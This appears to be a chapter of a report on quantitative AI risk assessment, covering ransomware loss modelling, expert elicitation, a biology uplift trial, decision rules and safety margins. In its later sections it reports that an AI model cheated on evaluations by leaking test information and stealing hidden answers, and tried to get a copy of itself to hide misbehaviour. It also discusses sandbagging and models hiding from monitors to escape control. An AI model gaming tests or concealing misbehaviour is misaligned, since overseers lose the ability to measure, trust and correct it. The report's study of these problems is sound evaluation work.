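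The ransomware example, whose figures are all invented, shows what a scenario must include. The actor is a criminal group of moderate skill, and the target is a small firm in a particular country. The attack has four steps, and each percentage below is the share of attempts reaching a step that succeed at it.

| Step | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the firm's network | 20% | 24% |
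| Take control of the important machines | 40% | 50% |
| Disable the backups | 50% | 50% |
| Lock the files before anyone intervenes | 50% | 50% |
| All four steps | 2% | 3% |

The column without AI is the baseline. Criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 200 of them succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000, so small firms lose $20 million a year. Getting into the network is the hardest step, since four attempts in five fail there. The model helps with this step, but helps slightly more with taking control of the machines.

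The model also does much of the routine work, so criminals can make 20,000 attempts a year instead of 10,000. Three per cent of these succeed, so 600 attacks cause losses of $60 million. The increase of $40 million is well over the tolerance of $25 million.

If the assessor had considered only how skilled the model is at hacking, the model would have seemed acceptable, because 10,000 attempts with a success rate of 3 per cent raise losses by only $10 million. Most of the added harm depends on the number of attacks, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure.

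### Working back from the tolerance to the tests

The assessor can also run the calculation in reverse, before there is a model to test. An increase of $25 million would bring total losses to $45 million, or 450 successful attacks at $100,000 each. This is 2.25 times the baseline of 200. If the loss per attack stays the same, a model reaches the limit when

(multiple of attempts) × (multiple of the success rate) = 2.25

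The model in the example scores 2 × 1.5 = 3. A model that didn't change the success rate could reach the limit by raising the number of attempts to 22,500. Another could reach it by raising both the number of attempts and the success rate by 50%.

The equation makes it easy to write two examples close to the limit. Suppose two models both raise the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent. The first needs a person to choose each victim, so attempts rise by only 40 per cent. The multiple is 2.1, losses rise by $22 million, and the risk is tolerable. The second can choose victims without supervision, and attempts rise by 60 per cent. Its multiple is 2.4, losses rise by $28 million, and the risk is too high. The examples show testers that a model's ability to choose victims without supervision is worth measuring.

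The tests have to be sensitive enough to detect such differences. If a model doubles the number of attempts, it reaches the limit when the success rate rises from 2 to 2.25 per cent. By the usual statistical standards, a tester would need about 52,000 simulated attacks with the model and 52,000 without it to detect that rise reliably. To detect the rise from 20 to 24 per cent in the first step, a tester would need about 1,700 trials with the model and 1,700 without it. Breaking an attack into steps therefore makes testing much easier, although 1,700 trials is still far more than anyone could run with human volunteers.

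### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

Nobody can observe before release that a model will double the number of attacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose estimating such effects from test scores, with experts supplying the link. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each one into quantities that an expert could estimate. For cyberattacks these are the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the chance of passing each step, and the damage from a successful attack.
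3. Estimate the quantities for a world without useful AI, mainly from past incidents.
4. For each quantity, choose an indicator, usually the score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how the quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers into a range for the yearly harm.

In the fifth step, the researchers show experts a benchmark task and ask them to imagine that it is the hardest task a model can solve more than nine times out of ten. Each expert estimates how likely a criminal group with that model would be to succeed at a given step of the attack, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true probability lies in that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

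In the sixth step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range for average yearly losses. This range reflects how unsure the experts are about the average, not how much losses vary from year to year.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It took its scores from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

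One of the nine scenarios, ransomware against firms with about 75 to 250 employees, is a real counterpart of the invented example. The researchers estimated that, without AI, ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4 per cent of attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Together, these estimates imply losses of about $102 million a year. As a rough check, the researchers scaled the groups' ransom income up to all comparable criminals and got about $600 million a year. The analysis company Chainalysis put actual ransom payments worldwide at $813 million in 2024.

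The scenario is much narrower than its name suggests. The researchers began with about 700 groups and individuals who use ransomware supplied by others, and narrowed these to ten gangs. Each gang has about ten members, prefers firms of this size, both steals and locks its victims' data, and gets in by one particular kind of route. The $102 million therefore falls far short of the total cost of ransomware to small firms.

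### What the nine cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. Estimates were generally higher still for a hypothetical model that could reliably solve the hardest tasks the researchers sampled from the two benchmarks. With existing AI, the estimated risk rose most for invoice fraud by amateurs, because models can already write personalized emails and gather information about victims.

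The main cause of the increases varied by scenario. In some, AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging. This supports the point from the invented example that a test of hacking skill misses part of the risk. There was no clear sign in the models that AI would help ransomware gangs move from small firms to large ones.

The estimated risk fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. One reason the researchers give is that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. The other is a flaw in the estimates, which covered a narrower range with AI than without it. This cut off the highest values and lowered the average, so these two results are poor evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

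The ranges were probably too narrow because most of the experts were simulated. Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and the nine who agreed to take part each gave up to 50 estimates, with reasons, over weeks or months. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

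In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average. But their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the total increase was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the human experts were right, the other eight results are probably too low as well.

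Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now. They assume that criminals have full use of the AI and that defenders do not improve in response, so their results are closer to inherent risk than to the risk that remains after a developer adds safeguards.

### Bands, bottlenecks and networks

Other researchers have chosen different ways to get from a scenario to an estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use broad bands in place of exact probabilities. Murray and colleagues give their formula:

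P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The chance of a scenario is 1 in 1,000 if the capability certainly exists, the chance of misuse is 1 in 10, and the chance that misuse leads to harm is 1 in 100. Each likelihood band covers roughly a factor of ten or more, so the assessor doesn't have to choose between 1 in 800 and 1 in 1,200. The assessor then combines the band with a severity level, from marginal to globally catastrophic, to place the risk on a ten-level scale.

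This suits poorly understood risks, but it would not work for the invented tolerance, because success rates of 2 and 4.5 per cent would probably fall in the same band even though only the second is enough to reach the limit.

Wisakanto and colleagues are more ambitious about finding scenarios. Jackson and colleagues explain that assessors examine a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. Assessors also trace paths forward from the system and backward from possible harms, and consider what could happen whether the system does something well or badly. The search is thorough, but Murray and colleagues warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

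*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) measures cost instead of probability. According to Murray and colleagues, Rodriguez's team used more than 12,000 real incidents to choose typical attacks, then asked experts which steps were bottlenecks, defined as those using at least 10 per cent of an attack's resources. The team then measured how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. In a hypothetical attack costing $50,000, finding a way in accounts for $20,000. A model that halves the cost of that step makes the whole attack 20 per cent cheaper. A model that removes a $1,000 step saves only 2 per cent, even if the skill looks impressive in a test.

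Lower costs are a good reason to expect more attempts, so the two approaches can support each other. But someone still has to estimate how many more attacks criminals would make if each were 20 per cent cheaper. Cost is also hard to measure because it combines money, time and knowledge.

Jackson and other colleagues have proposed a fourth approach, which uses a Bayesian network instead of following individual attacks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability that depends on its causes. Their network includes defences as well as attackers' abilities, and assessors can update it when new evidence arrives. However, a standard network cannot contain loops, such as attackers adapting to a new defence and defenders then adapting to them. It can also become unmanageable, because an item with ten yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of 1,024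 combinations.

### Scenarios that nobody wrote down

Scenarios can only cover dangers that somebody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

Even careful modellers leave out many possible scenarios. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and type of attack, and had to choose a few. They favoured combinations that had been common in the past, and acknowledge that this biases the selection against new ones, such as an AI agent attacking driverless cars with software that spreads by itself. Modellers normally add a small probability for routes to harm that they haven't thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero to keep their first models simple, which probably makes the estimates slightly too low.

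They defend this by arguing that new kinds of attack will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. This is plausible for ransomware, since criminals tend to keep using methods that work. It is less convincing for a model with abilities that no previous attacker had, because past attacks are a poor guide to what people will try with it.

Omissions also make it harder to compare scenarios with an overall tolerance. Murray and colleagues suggest working out how much of the wider risk a scenario represents and scaling the limit accordingly. If ransomware against small firms made up a fifth of all losses from cyberattack, and the tolerance for all such losses were an increase of $125 million, the limit for that scenario would be an increase of $25 million. But a model might greatly increase invoice fraud and hardly affect ransomware, so today's shares may be a poor predictor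 of where the increase will fall.

Scenarios are therefore better at showing that a model is too dangerous than at showing that it is safe. One credible scenario with a $40 million increase puts a model over a $25 million limit. Twelve scenarios that each stay far below the limit are much weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the harm might come through a scenario that wasn't among them.

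### Steps that depend on one another

Suppose an attack has four steps, and criminals pass each step half the time. Multiplying the four chances gives a success rate of about 6 per cent. But perhaps half the firms have good defences, and criminals pass each step 20 per cent of the time there and 80 per cent of the time at the other firms. The average for each step is still 50 per cent, but the true success rate is about 21 per cent, because nearly all the successes come from the weaker firms.

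Murray and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this mistake by asking experts how likely a step is to succeed *given* that the previous one did. In the case above, a well-informed expert would give the second step a 68 per cent chance, since most of the firms criminals have already entered are the weaker ones. Multiplying the probabilities then gives the right answer, provided the experts do reason this way.

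Other connections are harder to handle. More criminals will probably attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, and Murray and colleagues concede that their models omit this. Suppose there is an even chance that the AI model in the ransomware example has no effect, and an even chance that it triples attempts and doubles the success rate. On average, attempts double and the success rate rises by half, just as before, and multiplying these averages gives losses of $60 million. But losses are $20 million in the first case and $120 million in the second, so the actual average is $70 million.

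Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume their quantities are independent, and that this is rarely justified. Checking every connection is a lot of work, since ten quantities form 45 pairs. It may be better to look first for a cause that affects all of them. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately does worse in tests, every estimate in every scenario will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this source of error to matter more than any other.

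### Experts who disagree

Suppose three experts estimate how much a model would add to yearly losses, and their estimates are $5 million, $10 million and $90 million. The mean is $35 million, which exceeds the $25 million limit, but the median is $10 million, which is well within it. A developer that chooses between the mean and the median after seeing the estimates is in effect choosing the result, so it should decide which to use beforehand, just as it should set the tolerance beforehand. Murray and colleagues draw on one expert at a time, which keeps the extreme estimate in the total, so their method behaves like the mean.

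In the study, the human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of passing a step. That disagreement grew as the hypothetical model became more capable, which is unfortunate because a developer most needs the estimates when its model is close to the limit. Some answers were also odd. One expert gave a figure for criminals with AI that was a third of the figure without it, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability.

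Written estimates show where people disagree. If the experts agree that a model raises hackers' success rate by half, but one expects attempts to rise by a fifth and another expects them to quadruple, another hacking test would waste money. A study of how criminals spend their time would help more. If the experts had only called the risk "moderate" or "serious", nobody would know which study to commission.

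There is also some evidence that specialists notice bad numbers. Murray and colleagues sent a reviewer 12 baseline probabilities after secretly replacing three of them, and the reasons behind them, with false ones. He objected to all three. The test was small, with only one reviewer, and it covered attacks without AI, for which he had past cases to draw on.

### Harms without a history

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, is a much harder case. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls such scenarios unprecedented by definition and concludes that early estimates must rely heavily on experts. It notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses expert estimates for nuclear power plants. But nuclear experts can check their estimates against failure records,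 and no comparable records exist for loss of control.

The absence of a harm can be evidence of how likely it is when people could already have caused it. If nobody had carried out a certain kind of biological attack in 50 years, the yearly chance was probably no higher than about 6 per cent, because at that rate 50 years without an attack would happen less than one time in 20. An assessor could treat this as an upper bound on the baseline and then ask how much a model adds to the risk. There is no such bound for loss of control, because the systems that could cause it did not exist, and a multiple such as 2.25 is useless when the baseline is zero.

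Murray and colleagues think their method can extend to loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. A loss-of-control scenario can be useful even without probabilities. An assessor might write that to escape human control, a model would have to hide its intentions from monitors, copy itself to outside computers, and keep those copies running after its developer noticed. If good evidence shows that the model can't do one of these things, it can't escape by that route for now. If it can do all three, the developer has a reason to act even though nobody can quantify the risk.

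Terrorism insurance offers another argument for using scenarios. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers had to price a risk that had very little relevant history and came from an enemy that adapts to defences. Companies that already modelled hurricanes for insurers listed many possible attacks, combining different targets with different weapons, and asked counterterrorism specialists to judge how likely they were. Insurers used the results to set premiums and to avoid covering too many buildings near the same likely target.

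This precedent shows that people can use scenarios to make useful decisions even with little historical data and an opponent who thinks strategically. It gives less reason to trust the estimated chance of a catastrophe. A 2002 US law committed the government to covering most of the insurers' losses above a certain level, so insurers did not have to rely fully on their estimates for the worst attacks. Insurers can also change their prices every year, whereas a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

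### Numbers that look more exact than they are

For ransomware attacks on small firms by criminals using the best AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure was about $103 million a year. But the middle 90 per cent of the estimates ran from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold range.

Average losses can also obscure the risk of a rare disaster. Suppose a model leaves ordinary losses at $20 million a year but adds a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that costs $2.5 billion. This raises average losses by $25 million a year, which just reaches the limit in the invented example. Many people would still find this model far more alarming than one that adds $25 million in losses every year. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such extremes separately, and add that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a certain amount. A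 government could set a second limit on that chance.

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers are still better than adjectives because they can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts that losses will rise tenfold and they hardly change, its builders have to look for the mistake, whereas a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase losses could fit almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions ahead of experiments that compare people working with and without AI.

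Data on real losses may not correct the estimates quickly, because several AI systems improve at once, defences change, and records of attacks often leave out whether the criminals used AI. Jackson and colleagues expect reliable data on attacks *without* AI to become scarce as more criminals adopt it, so the baseline will become less certain. Experiments with recruited volunteers may then be the only good way to measure what AI adds.

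The figures are most useful when every plausible value gives the same answer. If the plausible range for the multiple in the ransomware example were 2.6 to 5, the model would be over the limit of 2.25 at any value in that range. If the range were 1.5 to 6, it would include the limit, and the developer would need a rule for such cases, such as a safety margin.

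## Deciding when the test evidence is uncertain

The estimated range of risk often includes the limit, because a test score is only indirect evidence of risk. To estimate risk from a score, an assessor has to assume that the testers drew out most of what the model can do and that it behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. The assessor also has to assume that the tasks were hard enough to show what the model cannot do, and that people could reproduce its test results in the real world.

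### What a test score can miss

*Elicitation* is the work of drawing out a model's abilities, for example by rewording the instructions, giving the model more time to reason or connecting it to tools. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gives an example of how much can stay hidden without it. The study took 20 decisions from the records of real biology laboratories and asked AI agents which step the laboratory should take next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents had the knowledge to do better. This score therefore probably understates how much such a model could help a trained biologist, who could supply the hints, though it may be about right for a novice, who could not.

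How hard testers should try to elicit a model's abilities depends on who might misuse it. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code that covers severe risks, requires developers to elicit at least as much ability as the attackers in the relevant scenario could.

Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers try 50 sets of instructions on the same questions and report the best score, part of the improvement is luck. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It suggests that testers explore with two to five questions, refine their methods on another 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. A 60-question test might leave 15 questions for that score. If a model answered nine of them correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 36 to 80 per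 cent, so this advice is useful only for long tests.

The number of attempts matters too. A model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time. The 65 per cent figure is more relevant for a criminal who can see at once whether an attack has worked and try again, while the single-attempt rate of 10 per cent applies to someone who gets only one chance.

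Models may also behave differently when something in the instructions suggests a test. They might act more safely than usual or deliberately do worse on the test. Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working out how to measure that.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. If one model solves 97 out of 100 tasks and its successor solves 99, the successor may be slightly or far better, and the testers can conclude only that it can do nearly all the tasks they set. Automatic marking also encourages testers to choose skills that a computer can mark, which may not be the skills that matter most for harm.

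### What the Network's members agreed

The International Network's members discussed many of these problems in San Diego in December 2025. AISI afterwards listed eight areas of consensus, beginning with the need for a clear objective. Three of the others concern the quality of the result:

- Evaluators should estimate performance realistically, which may mean the best a model can do or what it would do in ordinary use, depending on the objective.
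- They should check their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should make results robust and general, with estimates of uncertainty and with tools like those people would really use.

Three more concern reporting. Evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. When they use results to support claims about the real world, they should state their reasons and uncertainties. The members also agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently across them.

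An official who reads a report written this way could tell a weak test from a strong one, but none of the eight points covers what to do if the test is weak. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which hosted the meeting, called the consensus "preliminary".

The members had not settled five questions: whether to use risk models, what evaluators with limited resources should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them. By July 2026, members had written articles on three of these, including INESIA's on priorities. Singapore's institute recommended realistic test environments and measuring both a system's result and how the system reaches it. Canada's institute argued for sharing as much as possible but withholding sensitive material, such as biological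 test questions and methods of getting past safeguards. These are the views of individual institutes and not yet of the Network.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a model's laboratory skill becomes practical skill in the people who use it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for an eight-week study from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

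Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence for making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the core sequence. Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant among all 153 participants. The group with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (69 per cent against 55) and did so about six days sooner. More people in that group also reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

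Because so few people finished, the researchers later built a statistical model that pooled the results from all five tasks. The model estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62). For the core sequence as a whole, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

Suppose an assessor will tolerate AI making novices at most twice as likely to succeed at a typical task. The results of 5.2 and 6.6 per cent do not establish that the models gave no help or stayed within that limit. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent of people without AI would finish and 40.4 per cent of those with it. With the much lower rate they saw, they calculated that a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence.

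The pooled estimate of 1.42 is more informative. It is within the tolerance of 2, but its interval extends beyond that. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, the true value has about a one in eight chance of being above 2. The assessor should conclude that these models were probably within the limit, but that the trial does not establish it. An assessor with a tolerance of 3 could be much more confident, because the whole interval is below 3.

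A larger trial might have settled the matter, but it would have needed at least three times as many participants, or nearly 500, to bring the upper end of the interval down to 2 with the same best guess. Even that figure assumes that all the uncertainty shrinks as more people take part, but some of it comes from differences between tasks, which more participants would not reduce.

The result also applies only to certain models and users. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their figures may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, since models improve and people get better at using them. But they also gave participants a working laboratory and simplified some tasks, so a real novice would face obstacles that the trial left out.

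How quickly the result goes out of date depends on why the models helped so little. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better from watching than from reading. If that was the main obstacle, improving the written advice would make only a modest difference. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the participants' conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026) and found that the advice was often wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This is a good reason not to apply the estimate of 1.42 to the newer models, although it doesn't show how many novices would succeed with them.

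### A measurement that depended on cheating

METR ran into a different problem in June 2026, when it tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR reports this ability as a 50 per cent time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the figure is the time people would need for tasks that the model completes on half of its attempts, not how long the model can run without stopping.

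METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. By cheating METR means exploiting a fault in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the tests METR would use to mark it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate then depended on how METR scored these attempts:

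| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest of the three figures is nearly seven working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

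Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task honestly, though it may never have tried, while counting it as success assumes that it could have. Both assumptions are doubtful. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids them, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks where it most needed data.

The best way to score a test run in which the model cheats may depend on the risk being assessed. A stolen answer is poor evidence that a model could carry out months of AI research. But if the assessor is worried about cyberattacks, the ability to find and exploit a weakness in the test environment is part of the danger, so a score of zero would be misleading.

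METR still concluded, from other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Combining several weak sources of evidence in this way is reasonable, but the scores came from the company whose model METR was judging, and a past trend offers little protection against a model that departs from it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR did not change its conclusions as a result, but it warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

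An earlier measurement was much easier to use. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that range was below six hours, and the estimate agreed with METR's other evidence, so METR could describe the model as a low-risk improvement on its predecessor without deciding which figure to believe.

OpenAI detected incidents of Sol misbehaving inside the company and shared them with METR, which took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But in one incident, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR wrote that it could become *more* concerned if future models misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A developer cannot settle that doubt by running the same tests again. METR thinks that outsiders would need deep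 access to the company's internal systems to settle it.

### Three rules for deciding

A developer facing such uncertainty could use one of three rules to decide whether to carry out the response it planned for a model over the limit, such as adding safeguards. It could respond only if its best estimate is over the limit. It could respond if the upper bound, usually the top of a 95 per cent interval, is over the limit. Or it could respond unless it can rule out that the model is over the limit.

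The table applies the rules to the two cases, using the tolerances of 2 and 3 for the trial and an invented limit of 100 hours for Sol. It uses only METR's measurement from the evidence on Sol.

| Rule | Trial, limit of 2 | Trial, limit of 3 | Sol, limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | Don't act | Don't act | Act only if cheating counts as success |
| Upper bound | Act | Don't act | Act unless cheating counts as failure |
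| Act unless ruled out | Act | Act | Act |

The last two rules differ because an interval covers only some of the possible errors. The trial's upper bound of 2.62 allows for chance differences between participants and for differences between tasks, but not for newer models or better-trained users. A developer that has to *rule out* a tripling would therefore need more evidence than the trial provides.

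Any rule will sometimes lead to a false alarm, in which the developer restricts a model that was within the limit, or to a miss, in which it releases one that was not. If *p* is the probability that the model is over the limit, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, then acting has the lower expected cost when

p > F / (F + M)

When the chance of exceeding the limit is one in eight, as in the trial, the developer should act if a miss would do more than seven times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet for help with a biological weapon, since a miss could contribute to thousands of deaths, while a false alarm might mean some months of unnecessary filtering. For a model that writes slightly better scam emails, the two harms may be much closer, and the best estimate would often be good enough to decide on.

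#### Best estimate

Acting on the best estimate produces the fewest false alarms. Customers keep access to useful models, and the developer doesn't spend its safety budget on dangers that probably aren't there. But the rule ignores how uncertain the estimate is. Two models with a best estimate of 1.42 would be treated the same even if one's interval ended at 1.5 and the other's at 10. A developer also gains little from running a larger trial once a small one has produced a reassuring estimate.

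#### Upper bound

Acting on the upper bound gives the developer a reason to test properly, because a bigger and better trial usually narrows the interval and may bring its upper end below the limit. It also causes more false alarms, particularly where good evidence is expensive. The rule works badly when the interval itself is unreliable. The upper bound for Sol was either 40 or 11,400 hours, depending on a scoring choice that METR could not settle with any statistical method. If a model deliberately does worse in a test, the whole interval may be too low.

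#### Act unless ruled out

The third rule should miss the fewest dangerous models. OpenAI followed something close to it in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and again in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. In both cases it acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. (It later used similar reasoning about GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold.)

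If the biology designation was a false alarm, the safeguards blocked researchers' legitimate questions, and OpenAI spent money and staff time on protection it did not need. If OpenAI had kept the lower designation and been wrong, a novice might have received serious help with a weapon before anyone noticed. The trial by Hong and colleagues took place that same summer and used models from OpenAI and its rivals, though ChatGPT agent was not among those the researchers listed. Its modest estimate gives some support to the view that the designation was more cautious than necessary for novices, but the trial was too small to show that.

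In cybersecurity, a false alarm probably disrupts ordinary use more. A company checking its own network for weaknesses needs much the same help as a criminal looking for a way in, so restrictions meant for attackers can easily slow down defenders. But a miss could let criminals attack many companies before the developer had working safeguards. That risk seems enough to justify the precaution in February 2026, if defenders could still get the help they needed.

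The main weakness of this rule is that proving a model can't do something is very hard. As models improve, a developer may find that it can rule out almost nothing, and it will then give every new model the same designation, whether the model is barely capable or extremely dangerous. False alarms are also hard to discover afterwards. If no attack occurs, the safeguards may have prevented it, or the model may never have been able to help. A developer that acts as a precaution should therefore set a date for reviewing the decision and say what evidence would reverse it.

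The three rules can work together. When a response is cheap and easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring of accounts that ask about dangerous pathogens, it makes sense to act unless the risk has been ruled out. Cancelling a model should usually require stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is catastrophic. Under the EU Code, developers may proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable, which places the burden of proof on them. A recital in the Code also recognises the importance of precaution where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. But developers make the determination themselves, and the Code does not prescribe any of the three rules.

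### Safety margins

A safety margin is a gap a developer keeps between the estimated risk and the limit to allow for error. It resembles acting on the upper bound, but the developer can use it without a reliable interval and can choose its size before seeing any results.

Signatories of the EU Code must include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. It has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

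1. *The sources of risk.* A model may become more capable after the assessment, for example.
2. *The assessment.* Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, and similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
3. *The mitigations.* Users may get round the safeguards, switch them off or subvert them.

The Code sets no minimum and requires only that the margin be "appropriate" for the risk. But before placing a model on the market, a developer must report the details of its margin to the European AI Office, along with the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. The AI Office can then at least question the size of the margin.

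A developer might set the figure by choosing an allowance for each of the three areas. Suppose it expects improvements after release to raise the added harm by up to 25 per cent, thinks the harm may be 30 per cent higher than its tests showed, and allows another 25 per cent for failing safeguards. Multiplying 1.25, 1.3 and 1.25 gives about 2, so it would double its estimate before comparing it with the limit.

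In the ransomware example, small firms lose $20 million a year without the model, and the tolerance is an increase of $25 million. With a margin of two, the estimated increase can be at most $12.5 million, because doubling it gives $25 million. Total estimated losses can then reach $32.5 million, which is 1.625 times the baseline. The limiting multiple therefore falls from 2.25 to 1.625:

| Multiple of baseline losses | Estimated increase | Increase after doubling | Within the tolerance? |
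|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 1.625 | $12.5 million | $25 million | Exactly at the limit |
| 2.1 | $22 million | $44 million | No |
| 3 | $40 million | $80 million | No |

With the margin, the model with a multiple of 2.1, which needed a person to choose each victim, is no longer tolerable. A model that doubles the number of attempts now exceeds the limit even if it doesn't make any attack more likely to succeed. If a model raises the success rate from 2 to 3 per cent, it can raise the number of attempts by only about 8 per cent with the margin, down from 50 per cent without it.

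Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on how wrong the estimates are. If the true increase for the model at 2.1 is $22 million, as estimated, the margin has caused a false alarm. If the true increase is $33 million, 50% above the estimate, the margin has prevented a miss. But a margin of two would not cover errors as large as the tenfold gaps between human and simulated experts in the cyber study by Murray and colleagues. A margin of ten would reduce the limiting multiple to 1.125 and rule out nearly every model, so a developer in that position would do better to improve the estimates.

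Predictions can overestimate danger as well as underestimate it. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4 per cent of novices with AI to complete the core sequence, almost eight times the share that did. A developer should record its predictions and adjust the margin in either direction as evidence accumulates. However, a record of ordinary attacks may reveal little about errors in estimates of rare disasters.

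Margins can also pile up unnoticed. If four analysts each double their part of an estimate to be safe, and somebody multiplies the parts together, the result is 16 times the best guess. The analysts should instead give their best estimates, and the developer should apply one visible margin at the end. If the developer already compares the upper bound of the uncertainty interval with the limit, it should add a margin only for errors that the interval leaves out, such as those caused by a model deliberately underperforming in the test.

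## Matching safeguards to the assessed level of risk

A developer whose model exceeds the limit has to choose safeguards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes asked for mitigation that is "proportionate and effective" but did not define either word. A workable definition is that mitigation is proportionate if it brings the residual risk within the tolerance and costs no more than any equally effective alternative. The cost includes both the developer's spending and what customers lose when a safeguard blocks legitimate work.

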